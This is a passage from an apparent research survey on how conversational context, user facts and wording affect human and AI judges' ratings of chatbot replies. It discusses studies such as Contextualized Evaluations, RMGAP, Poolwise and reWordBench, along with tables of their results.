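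Disagreement among workers can't easily explain the change in ratings. For relevance, a yes-or-no question, workers who saw the same amount of history had a kappa of 0.53. This means that two workers agreed on about 76% of replies if they used both labels equally, and on more if they favoured one. Relevance labels given with no history matched those given with the full history for 61% of replies. For usefulness, rated on a three-point scale, a kappa of 0.56 means that two workers who saw the same history agreed on at least about 71% of replies, but the labels given with no history and with the full history matched for only 14.6%. With 40 conversations, each percentage could easily be off by ten points, but the gap for usefulness would still be wide.

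These look like changes of value. A recommendation names the same film whatever came before it, but how well the film seemed to suit the request varied. Strictly speaking, the value to the user did not change, because only the workers' knowledge of the request differed. In the terms of Pitis and colleagues, the workers without the history inferred the wrong context. Some replies may also have conveyed something different, for instance if they referred back to "that one", but ratings of relevance and usefulness cannot show whether they did.

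A follow-up suggests that judges may need very little context. Siro and colleagues showed workers only one part of the history, the user's first message asking for a film or stating a preference. Agreement was higher than with the full history, at 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness. GPT-4 summaries helped less, giving 0.60 and 0.63. A developer deciding which differences between conversations should count might therefore start with the user's stated request. But the users in this dataset rarely changed their minds about what they wanted. Workers can also agree on a wrong rating, and Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the users to check against.

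### Adding facts about the user

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used prompts that leave out something the answer depends on. One example is "Is coffee good for you?", because a reply about antioxidants and alertness would be unacceptable to users with certain health conditions. They sampled 3,580 prompts from five collections used to compare chatbots and kept the 1,881 that all three language models they used classified as needing more context.

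Language models then wrote follow-up questions, such as whether the user has hypertension, and a set of possible answers to each. Prompts had about nine questions on average. Choosing one answer to each question produced an invented user. When 251 people checked a sample, they rated about 76% of the questions as important and about 90% of the answer sets as realistic.

Three pairs of chatbots answered the prompts, and judges compared the two replies in each pair. In the ordinary condition, neither the chatbots nor the judges had the context. In the fixed-reply condition, the judges saw the context beside the same replies. In the rewritten-reply condition, the chatbots also had the context and wrote new replies to suit it. Only the fixed-reply condition isolates the effect of showing the context to the judges.

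For each pair of chatbots and each condition, three people compared the replies to each of 100 prompts. Malaviya and colleagues also used five language models as judges, but never let a model judge its own replies. They used the majority verdict for each comparison and excluded comparisons without a majority. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of wins for the first chatbot, wins for the second, and ties.

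| Chatbots and judges | No context | Fixed replies, judges see the context | Rewritten replies, chatbots and judges see the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, human judges | 40.2 / 48.8 / 11.0 | 40.9 / 50.5 / 8.6 | 52.7 / 33.0 / 14.3 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, AI judges | 39.1 / 53.0 / 7.9 | 53.7 / 46.0 / 0.3 | 68.1 / 31.8 / 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, human judges | 58.8 / 37.5 / 3.8 | 45.9 / 36.5 / 17.6 | 55.6 / 24.4 / 20.0 |
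| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, AI judges | 47.4 / 47.1 / 5.6 | 44.9 / 54.6 / 0.6 | 75.3 / 24.5 / 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5, human judges | 38.8 / 54.1 / 7.1 | 36.7 / 50.0 / 13.3 | 49.4 / 34.5 / 16.1 |
| Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5, AI judges | 55.2 / 39.2 / 5.7 | 46.7 / 52.9 / 0.4 | 63.9 / 35.9 / 0.2 |

When the replies stayed the same, adding context never reversed human judges' ranking of two chatbots. GPT-4o won 40.2% of comparisons without the context and 40.9% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of wins against Llama fell from 58.8% to 45.9%, but Llama didn't gain because ties rose from 3.8% to 17.6%. Among comparisons that produced a winner, Claude's share fell only from 61% to 56%. The percentages fit 47 wins in 80 comparisons without the context and 39 in 85 with it. In samples that small, chance alone would change the share of wins this much roughly one time in ten. The rise in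 ties is much less likely to be due to chance.

Human judges reversed two of the three rankings when the chatbots rewrote their replies, putting GPT-4o ahead of Gemini and Gemma ahead of Jamba. Because the replies had changed, these reversals do not show that context changes the score of a given reply. They may mean only that one chatbot in each pair adapted better to the user.

AI judges responded more strongly to context alone than people did. When context was added but the replies stayed the same, the AI judges switched from favoring Gemini to favoring GPT-4o, and from Gemma to Jamba. They also went from an almost exact tie between Claude and Llama to a clear preference for Llama. They nearly stopped calling ties, while people called more ties for two of the three pairs. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges explicitly check each reply against each requirement, which magnifies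 small differences. People may have called ties because neither reply took the user into account. Using only AI judges would have made context seem more important than it was to the human judges.

Human judges also seemed to agree slightly more when they saw context. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of judges who sided with the majority. With fixed replies, it rose from 71% to 75%, from 66% to 71% and from 71% to 74% for the three pairs, but none of these increases was statistically significant. The only significant increase among people came with rewritten replies. Random answers also score high on this measure, with three judges averaging 63% if they chose each reply and a tie equally often, and 75% if they never chose a tie. Among AI judges, agreement on fixed replies rose by 8 to 11 points, and all three increases were significant.

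The judges may also have been reacting to a change in the task. Those with context marked whether each reply satisfied each of the user's follow-up answers before giving an overall preference. This checklist alone could produce more ties. It could also explain why judges with context mentioned style, tone or length less often in their written reasons, by about 5 to 7 percentage points. A fairer comparison would also give judges without context a checklist, perhaps about accuracy and clarity.

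Most of the added facts concern what the user needs, such as their budget, their expertise or how many people will eat the pie. These suggest changes of value. Health facts are closer to the ibuprofen case but harder to classify. The chatbots wrote the fixed replies without knowing that the user had hypertension, and a user who hadn't mentioned it would have little reason to read a cheerful answer about coffee as reassurance about blood pressure. But the judges saw the fact presented as the user's answer to a follow-up question. If they assumed that the chatbot had asked about hypertension and then ignored the answer, the reply would seem to imply that coffee was safe. The study cannot separate the two kinds of change, because preferences alone don't show which way the judges read the reply.

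Another part of the study examined how well one reply would serve different users. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the relevance of GPT-4o's replies on a five-point scale for users who differed in one respect, such as age or income. It rated the replies as better suited to people with a basic understanding of the topic than to experts, and to Western users and those with middle to high incomes. People also made ratings of this kind for 75 prompts, and these correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for cultural background and only 0.28 for income. People and Gemini thus agreed to some extent that the value of the same reply changes with the user, as in the pancake example.

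### Effects of context and inconsistent judges

Judges often change their minds even when the context stays the same. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants made the same choice 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. So if a third of these judges' choices changed when they saw the same replies in a different context, that would not be evidence that context mattered.

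Win rates are less vulnerable because random mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, but the mistakes also hide real effects. Suppose that each judge has a settled preference and reports the opposite with probability e, independently each time. The judge gives the same answer twice if both reports are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68,

which gives e = 0.2. If a fraction w of judges really prefer a reply, the fraction who choose it is

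0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w.

A context that changed the preferences of 20% of judges in the same direction would then shift the recorded choices by only 12 points. Claude's wins fell by about that much, so the real change could be larger than the recorded one, but given the small sample it could also be close to zero. Taking the majority of three judges recovers part of the shift lost to judges' mistakes. The value of e is a rough estimate because the repeat test was small, and some participants who didn't repeat their choice may have called a tie instead of picking the other reply.

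The overall win rate can also stay the same when results on individual prompts change, for example if the context turns ten prompts in GPT-4o's favour and ten others against it. The 0.7-point change for GPT-4o is therefore compatible with large effects on particular prompts. Malaviya and colleagues had three judges for each prompt in each condition, and detecting such effects would take many more.

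Context could also have little effect if judges barely read it. The closest evidence comes from de Langis and colleagues, who tracked reading with a mouse instead of an eye-tracker and counted a word as read if the pointer rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, participants read 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of those in the replies, and readers often skip short words such as "the" anyway. Participants therefore read the prompt at least as thoroughly as the replies, though they seldom went back to it. But the prompts averaged only 84 words, and the researchers had left out the longest tenth of the items. People may read less carefully when given a long conversation or nine answers about an invented user.

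Participants were more likely to skip words near the end of a reply. On average they skipped about 22 words in the reply they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. This could affect what a judge thinks a reply implies, because chatbots often put warnings last. A judge who stopped after "Many people take ibuprofen with food" might read it as permission even if advice to ask a doctor came later.

### Comparisons in which the replies change too

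Some studies vary the prompt and the reply together, which makes their results harder to interpret. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked both people and ChatGPT which of two replies to different prompts better answered its own prompt. The replies were summaries of Reddit posts and responses from helpfulness conversations.

In one example, judges compared replies to two different prompts, each of which had lost to a better answer to its own prompt. One user had asked why a dog without fleas kept scratching, and the chatbot suggested that the cause was dry skin and recommended a bath. The other user had asked for chili recipes, and the chatbot said that it had no experience of cooking. Judges preferred the reply about the dog because it at least answered the question. Overall, judges picked a winner in 71% of comparisons where both replies had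 won against their original rivals or both had lost. When one reply had won and the other had lost, judges preferred the earlier loser in 19% of cases and called a tie in 28%.

Bansal and colleagues take these results as a sign that preferences depend on the context of the comparison, but fixed scores are a simpler explanation, because a win shows only that a reply was better than its rival. If two replies to one prompt deserve scores of 1.0 and 0.5, and two replies to another prompt deserve 3.0 and 2.0, the worse reply to the second prompt should beat the better reply to the first without any score changing. The study did not test the same reply string after different prompts, so its results don't show a change in meaning or value.

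In the study, two people comparing replies to different prompts agreed 62% of the time on summaries and 69% on conversations, only a little less than the 69% and 70% for replies to the same prompt. To learn about prompt offsets, a researcher could therefore ask people whether the food reply answers prompt A or prompt B better. Bansal and colleagues warn that such judgments may be hard when the prompts differ greatly, as when one user wants to cook fried rice and another wants to steal a neighbour's wifi.

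*Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) studied implicatures in users' messages. Someone who writes "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" probably wants help, though the message doesn't ask for any. Hota and Jokinen wrote 30 prompts in which users implicitly asked for information, asked for guidance or expressed a feeling. Chatbots answered each prompt with and without a short note explaining which of these the user was doing.

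Eighty-four people rated the replies written with the note higher for relevance and quality. On a five-point scale, the ratings were 0.2 to 0.4 points higher when users wanted guidance or expressed a feeling. When users wanted information, the ratings were 0.21 points higher for relevance and 0.07 for quality, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Hota and Jokinen then showed ten pairs of replies side by side to 29 new people, who preferred the reply written with the note in 67.6% of 290 choices. This figure is weak evidence about replies in general, because the researchers chose the ten pairs from those whose earlier ratings differed by more than two points. The experiment also could not show that the same reply deserves different scores in different contexts, since the two replies in each pair used different words. Still, the results suggest that people reward a reply for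 addressing what the user implied, which judges must first infer from the prompt.

Judges may disagree about what the user implied. In an earlier part of the study, 51 people sorted the prompts into the three kinds. They all agreed on the clearest prompt, but only 43% chose the most common answer for the least clear one. Judges who disagree about what a user wants are likely to look for different things in the reply.

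### Whether a judge understands what the user would

Even a judge who has read the whole conversation may not understand a reply as the user would. The psychologists Schober and Clark tested a similar problem in 1989. A director told a matcher how to arrange twelve abstract figures, and they repeated the task with the same figures over several rounds. Overhearers then listened to a tape of the conversation and tried to arrange the figures too. They did worse than the matchers, although they heard the same words. They still did far better than chance, and those who heard the conversation from the start did better than those who heard it from the third round.

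Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) take this result to support a collaborative theory of understanding, in which speaker and listener work out together what they are referring to. The listener can suggest another description or ask the speaker to repeat something, and the speaker can add information and check that the listener has understood. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) describes overhearers as passive consumers of what this process produces.

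The experiment is about meaning because it measured which figure people thought the director was describing, not how much they liked the description. People drew different conclusions from the same words depending on their part in the conversation.

The crowdworkers who judged replies from Anthropic's model had taken part in the conversations, whereas the contractors who judged replies to OpenAI's customers were closer to overhearers. If a user and a chatbot have spent twenty messages settling what "the short version" of a document should contain, the user will understand a reply that mentions the short version, but a judge who reads the conversation quickly may find it vague and mark it down. The comparison with Schober and Clark's overhearers is limited, because people in that study had to invent descriptions for figures with no ordinary names, while most chatbot replies use familiar words.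 Judges can also reread a written conversation, which helps make up for not taking part.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares users' judgments with those of a language model. In the study, 87 people compared two chatbot replies to their own past questions, one written using stored facts about them and one written without those facts. GPT-5.2 then judged the pairs where users had clearly preferred one reply, with access to the same facts. It chose the personalised reply 67.2% of the time, while users chose it 45.0% of the time, and its choices matched theirs in only about 58% of cases. Knowing facts about a user was therefore not enough to predict what the user wanted. The study had no human outsiders, so it does not show whether people would have done better. Because the replies themselves also differed, it cannot separate change of meaning from change of value.

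Judges' assumptions about the task can also matter. Anand and Wagers warn in *Assessing the pragmatics of experiments* that the experimental setting affects what participants take the context to be. In one experiment from this line of research, students saw pictures such as a set of spice jars that all had red lids, then said whether it would be accurate to say that some of the spices had red lids. The sentence is literally true, so students who answered "no" had apparently taken "some" to imply "not all". Students who thought they were in an ordinary experiment gave such answers 48% of the time, compared with 38% for students who believed they were checking the work of annotators who might have made mistakes. Each group had only 20 people.

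The difference did not appear among crowdworkers in a second experiment, which is relevant because many judges of chatbot replies are crowdworkers. Their answers did depend on the preceding story, even though the sentence and the picture stayed the same. In one version, everybody had to throw out any spice with a red lid, so it mattered whether all the jars had one. In another, anyone who had eaten even one of the company's spices needed to see a doctor, so a single red lid was enough to matter. Because the question was about accuracy and not usefulness, this is better evidence of a change in meaning than the preference studies offer.

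The form of the question also affects the results. Degen and Goodman (2014) raise this problem in *Lost your marbles?* for experiments on how context affects implicatures. *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate* (2019) reports that even the number of available answers changes how often people seem to draw an implicature. A preference task that allows ties might likewise produce different results from one that forces a choice.

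The lower rate among students who thought they were checking annotations may not mean that fewer of them noticed the implicature. The researchers suggest that people develop a sense of what counts as false for a particular task, and that a true but incomplete sentence may not count. When participants commented on their answers afterwards, 73% of the comments showed awareness that "all" was an alternative. One person wrote that "all" would have been better but that "some" was true. A judge of chatbot replies could reason the same way, noticing that the food reply implies permission to take ibuprofen but not marking it down because everything it states is true.

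## Tests of reward models and AI judges on unchanged replies

When Malaviya and colleagues showed AI judges facts about the user, the judges reversed their rankings within two pairs of chatbots, even though the replies were unchanged. Human judges did not reverse theirs. If a scorer responds too little or too much to context, any chatbot trained on its scores will learn the same fault.

### Pairs that only the context can decide

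Ordinary comparisons are a poor test of attention to context, because one reply is often better in almost any context. Every comparison in the Preference Bench dataset comes with a context, but GPT-4 Turbo picked the right reply 85.4% of the time without the context and 86.0% with it.

Pitis and colleagues built pairs of comparisons with the same prompt and the same two replies but different contexts, chosen so that the better reply in one context is the worse reply in the other. A model that ignored the context would rank the replies the same way both times and be right once. GPT-4 Turbo generated about 11,000 of these pairs, and the researchers set 1,000 aside for testing.

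In one pair, the user wants a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply is about vitamins and the history of the topping, and the other is about sales. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class and the second for a student entering a business competition. Each context was written both as a criterion, which names what the reply should contain, such as verified nutritional facts, and as a scenario, which only describes the user's situation.

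| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 52% | 93% | 81% |
| UltraRM, a reward model | 52% | 88% | 77% |
| A reward model based on Mistral 7B | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| The same model after training on such pairs | 51% | 99% | 96% |
| People (100 samples) | – | 97% | 95% |

A model would score 75% if it followed the scenario in half the cases and ignored it in the rest. People did almost as well with scenarios as with criteria, but the untrained models did much worse with scenarios. A scenario requires the judge to work out what the user needs from who the user is, as real conversations usually do. Training removed most of the models' gap between scenarios and criteria, though the test items came from the same generator as the training items.

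Pitis and colleagues also tried contexts that should override ordinary quality. In one, the user was collecting bad examples, so poor replies should get higher ratings. On Preference Bench, the 8B version of Llama 3 Instruct still chose the ordinarily better reply 87% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo mostly followed the instruction, choosing that reply 31% of the time. Another context called for random ratings, which should have lowered this rate to 50%, but the Mistral reward model's rate stayed at 81%. Nobody trains a reward model on requests like these, so the failures are weak evidence about everyday use, but they do show that a model can ignore an explicit context when scoring replies.

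Prompt offsets can't produce or hide the reversals in these pairs. The reversals mostly reflect changes in a reply's value rather than its meaning. For example, both students would understand the vitamin essay the same way, but only one of them can use it.

### Four replies and four prompts

Reward models had improved by 2026, and Zhou and Li (2026) gave them a harder version of the task in *RMGAP*. They took existing prompts from four areas (chat, writing, reasoning and safety) and had language models write four replies to each, which differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then read all four replies and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that reply the only suitable choice. For example, one original prompt was about the meaning of "armed robbery". One of its new prompts asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal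 reply. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a long, casual one.

The finished benchmark has 1,097 sets of four replies. Random guessing would score 50% on pairs and 25% when picking one reply out of four. A model that ignored the prompts would get the same scores, because it would pick the same reply for all four prompts and that reply is right for only one of them.

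Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a small dedicated reward model, was the most accurate on pairs of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested, at 69.97%. It picked the right reply out of four 49.16% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model that Zhou and Li told to rank all four replies, scored 69.77% on pairs and 49.27% on picking one out of four. If Skywork's 70% success rate had applied independently to each of the three rivals, it would have put the right reply first only 34% of the time (0.7³). It did better because its mistakes were concentrated on certain prompts.

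Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of every prompt. Rewording a prompt, unlike changing the audience, shouldn't alter the ranking. Skywork ranked the four replies identically under all three wordings in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B. Developers who used the larger Qwen3-235B as a judge would get nearly the same accuracy but far less stable rankings.

Stability is of little use without accuracy, however. Zhou and Li also used as scorers two chatbots trained by direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues. Their accuracy on pairs was only about 55%, but they were as stable as Skywork, at 56% and 59%. A scorer whose scores didn't depend on the prompt would be perfectly stable. Training a reward model to ignore rewordings could make this problem worse unless its developers also check that it still responds to differences that matter.

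Most of the tailored prompts ask for a style or describe an audience, so RMGAP mainly tests changes of value. A teenager and a lawyer might learn much the same law from the terse definition, but the teenager would find it harder to use. The results may also depend on how the prompts were written. A model wrote them just after comparing the four replies, and real users describe what they want less neatly. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the items by hand but did not test whether a reward model with a higher score on RMGAP trains a better chatbot.

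### The same advice for different users

A judge can lower its score for a reply without changing the reply's ranking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured scores directly. They asked three chatbots general questions about money and health, such as how to decide between paying off debt and investing. OpenAI's model o3 then rated the safety of each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without any information about the user and again with user profiles. People with professional experience in finance or healthcare wrote the profiles, which described users of low, medium and high vulnerability and gave 14 facts such as income, debts and state of health.

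| Topic and chatbot | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |

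o3 rated the same advice about two points lower when judging it for a highly vulnerable user, moving it from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". One of the invented users is a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, who asks how someone could lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommends eating a little less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. This is reasonable for most people but could trigger a relapse in her. Only the last line tells people with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional. Her situation changes the value of the advice, since she would understand the instructions as anyone else would.

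Another case is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the reply tells him to put it all in a savings account while he thinks. Kempermann and colleagues count this as harmful because his card charges far more interest than the account would pay. But the reply's next step is to pay off high-interest debt. The advice harms him only if he stops after the first step or finds the plan too complicated to follow, and we can't tell from o3's score whether either would happen.

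The instructions to o3 also account for part of the effect. They allowed o3, when it had a profile, to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with strong resources. Even if o3 applied the deduction every time, it would leave 0.8 to 1.2 points of the fall for highly vulnerable users unexplained. The rises for low-vulnerability users were all smaller than one point, so the allowance alone could explain them. Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the ratings with those of human experts.

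The profiles did not change the chatbots' ranking by average score. For both topics, GPT-5 has the highest average in every column, followed by Gemini and then Claude. On average, a profile moved all three chatbots' scores in the same direction, much as a prompt offset would, though averages can hide reversals on particular questions. A developer choosing the best of three replies for a vulnerable user might therefore often pick the same one with or without the profile. But the profile would matter a lot if the developer blocked all advice rated below 4, because the average reply would pass without a profile and fail for every highly vulnerable group.

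### Replies under the wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether reward models score a reply higher under its own prompt than under other prompts. They scored each reply under its own prompt and under four others drawn at random from the same dataset. If the prompt made no difference, a reply's own prompt would give the highest score 20% of the time. Across six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a reply's own prompt gave the highest score for 88% to 99% of replies. On average, replies scored between 1.1 and 3.7 standard deviations of the models' normal scores higher under their own prompts than under the wrong ones.

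Because this result compares scores across prompts, the researchers checked whether it arose from some prompts raising the score of any reply. They replaced every reply with the same stock sentence, which thanked the user for the question. The original prompt then gave the highest score only 19% to 21% of the time, so the earlier result must come from the fit between prompt and reply.

Reward models recognise a reply to a different question much more easily than a reply written for the wrong audience. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was tested in both studies, scored the right prompt highest for 99% of replies here but picked the right reply for only 49% of prompts in RMGAP. Part of this difference may arise because one task varies the prompt and the other varies the reply. But the margin by which a reply's own prompt outscored the wrong prompts also shrank for all six models, though only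 slightly for one, when the wrong prompts were related requests instead of random ones.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also deleted everything before the user's last message in longer conversations. Across the 17 models they tried, the average change in the final reply's score ranged from 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations. The models evidently use earlier messages, as did the crowdworkers who rated film recommendations. But the shift could be the same for every reply, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of two replies would have changed.

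### When a prompt's average score matters

Prompt offsets start to matter when a developer pools replies to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, for example to use as training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two prompts have two replies each and the scores happen to match the replies' true quality.

| | Prompt 1, better reply | Prompt 1, worse reply | Prompt 2, better reply | Prompt 2, worse reply |
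|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Score minus the prompt's average | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring replies gets both replies to prompt 1, with an average quality of 3.25. If the developer first subtracts each prompt's average score from its replies' scores, the two highest-scoring replies are the better reply to each prompt, and the average quality falls to 2.75. Replies to the same prompt rank in the same order in both rows, so a test that compared only those replies would show no difference.

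Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the same loss in real data. They pooled 1,512 replies to 378 prompts, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. The selections of the six reward models had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then had two small chatbots write twelve more replies to each prompt, and subtracted the average score of those twelve from the scores of the original replies. Selecting by the adjusted scores lowered the average rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

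The size of the loss follows from which replies changed places:

change in average rating = share of selected replies replaced × (average rating of the newcomers − average rating of those they replaced).

For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, half of the selected replies were replaced. The new replies averaged 2.65 and the ones they replaced averaged 3.31, so the selection's average fell by 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33 points. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as AI judges, it fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points, respectively. On a separate set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, the share of selected replies that followed every instruction fell by 6 to 11 percentage points.

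*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) points out that a chatbot's average reward on a prompt may be impossible to predict because it includes the arbitrary offset. If it can be predicted, the likely reason is that developers build reward models from language models that already know a good deal. The Poolwise results suggest that reward models do gain some useful information about differences between prompts this way. Across prompts, the six models' average scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one stock instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

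But subtracting a prompt's average removes real differences in quality along with any arbitrary offset, because chatbots answer some prompts better than others. The loss therefore shows that the differences between prompts were useful overall, but not how much of them was offset. In a related dataset, HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores was between prompts. Cut-off scores also transferred badly. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of replies in one half of the first dataset kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

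Developers can make the offset meaningful by training on ratings as well as comparisons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on groups of four replies, with and without a term that pulled the average score for each prompt towards its average human rating. When choosing from a pool of new prompts, the larger of the two model sizes selected replies rated 0.12 points higher if it was trained with the term. Its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower with the term, at 75.3% instead of 76.1%, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have chosen the model that selected lower-rated replies. The researchers also trained chatbots on data selected with and without the prompt averages, and detected no difference between the chatbots.

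### Recovering what the speaker implied

A scorer could do well on every test so far without understanding implicature, which is what a remark conveys beyond its words. It would only need to know things like which essay suits a business student, or that weekly weighing is risky for someone recovering from anorexia. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests the understanding of implicature by keeping a speaker's question the same and changing the scene around it.

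One of Arai and Ren's questions is "Have you done your homework?" When a stern father asks his daughter this while she is playing a video game, he means that she should stop and do it. When a panicked student asks classmates, the question suggests that the student hasn't finished. The model reads the scene and the question, then picks the most likely implied comment from five options, so random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o wrote most of the material, and Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four of five people chose the same answer.

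On the 400 hardest items, o3 did best of the models with 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65%. GPT-5 got 62%, and people averaged 88%. The way Arai and Ren selected these items exaggerates the gap between models and people. They kept only items on which people agreed, which almost guarantees people a high score, and they counted an item as hard partly because models had disagreed with people about it. On all 819 items, GPT-4o reached 82%. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

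Many errors came from models reading too much into the scene. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a friendly offer, but a model chose the meaning "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks whether the child could turn the volume down. People took this as a request for less noise, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

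An AI judge with this habit might mark a reply down for an insult that no user would notice. The opposite error is the literal reading that would let the food reply pass after prompt B, and correcting one could make the other worse. For instance, telling a model to read charitably might help in the groceries example but also make it more likely to accept a reply that implies a dangerous drug is safe.

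Better instructions greatly improved small models' scores. Arai and Ren told models to consider the question, the evidence in the scene, and the speaker's intention, in that order. GPT-5 nano's score rose from 41% to 73% on the full set, but larger models gained little or nothing. The multiple-choice format makes the task easier than judging a chatbot's reply, because the right reading is always one of the five options and the model doesn't have to come up with it.

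### Judging well and writing well

A chatbot that writes tactful and relevant replies may not be able to judge them. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared the two abilities in up to 14 models, using three tasks. In one, the prompt rests on a false assumption, as in "How old is the current king of France?" As a speaker, the model has to reject the assumption, and as a listener, it has to say whether someone else's answer rejected it. Another task concerns small choices of wording, such as "the sun" instead of "a sun", and the third concerns logical deduction.

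Many models did better as listeners than as speakers, but part of the advantage may come from the form of the tasks. On one set of false assumptions, Mistral 7B rejected 2% as a speaker and judged just over 30% of answers correctly as a listener. The listener had three labels, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time. The comparison is fairer in the wording task, where speakers and listeners both had two options. Qwen3 14B did 56 points better as a listener on that task, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored perfectly as speakers but 14 and 18 points lower as listeners.

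Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether the two abilities go together on individual items. For each model they calculated

P(writes correctly | judged correctly) − P(writes correctly | judged wrongly).

A large positive difference means the model tends to write well on the items it judges well. For GPT-4o, the difference was 94 percentage points on one set of false assumptions (97% against 3%) but −36 points in the wording task (64% against 100%). Developers can't infer how well a model judges from how well it writes, so they have to test it as a judge on the kind of case that matters to them. None of the three tasks involves implicature, and Sieker and Zarrieß warn that the pattern may not extend to it.

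### From understanding to scores

None of these studies measured whether models that are better at recovering implicatures are also better at scoring replies. Arai and Ren tested how models interpret questions but collected no scores for replies. Zhou and Li, Kempermann and colleagues, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski collected scores but didn't examine what the models took the replies to imply.

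A reward model can rank replies correctly without detecting what they imply. After prompt B, where the user has weak kidneys, it could score "Ask your doctor first" above the food reply only because judges in its training data favoured caution whenever a prompt mentioned ibuprofen and kidneys. The case of the leaflet writer with weak kidneys would reveal this shortcut, because the model would probably still score the doctor reply higher even though the food reply answers the question.

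Researchers could adapt the calculation of Sieker and Zarrieß to look for a connection. For many prompts, they would ask an AI judge what a reply suggests to the user, compare its answer with people's readings, and separately have it choose between that reply and another. They would then calculate

P(chooses as people do | reads the reply as people do) − P(chooses as people do | misreads the reply).

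A positive difference would be some evidence, but it could arise merely because some prompts are easy in both respects. For stronger evidence, the researchers could run an experiment that adds a sentence to the judge's instructions stating what people took the reply to suggest, or, in a control condition, an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If only the first sentence moved the judge's choices towards people's choices, then misreading was part of the problem, and a judge that understood replies better should give better scores.

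This works only for judges that can answer in words. With a standard reward model, researchers would have to infer its interpretation of a reply from how the score changes when they cancel an implicature or state it outright. They would also need human interpretations of chatbot replies in context, which preference datasets don't normally include.

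## Training reward models and chatbots to treat cases as equivalent

A developer who trains a reward model to give two replies the same score treats the replies as equivalent. They may be two wordings of one answer, or answers to two users who asked the same thing. In both cases, the replies can convey different things even if they state the same thing.

### Scoring a reply and its paraphrase alike

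Reward models often rank two replies differently when only the wording changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the items in RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should give the better of two replies the higher score. It used 28 kinds of alteration, such as typos, stray quotation marks and paraphrases, that were not meant to change which reply was better. In one item, the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" became "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", and the reply "Dolphin and shark" became "Shark and dolphin". Such paraphrasing lowered one reward model's accuracy from 91% to 75% and another's from 88% to 80%.

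At least one alteration changed the conveyed meaning. The researchers added the comment "# bad" to each line of a correct program and "# good" to each line of a faulty one, and one model's accuracy fell from 96% to 10%. The comments don't affect what the programs do, but a programmer who labels their own code bad is usually admitting a fault. A judge who can't run the code therefore has some reason to believe the label.

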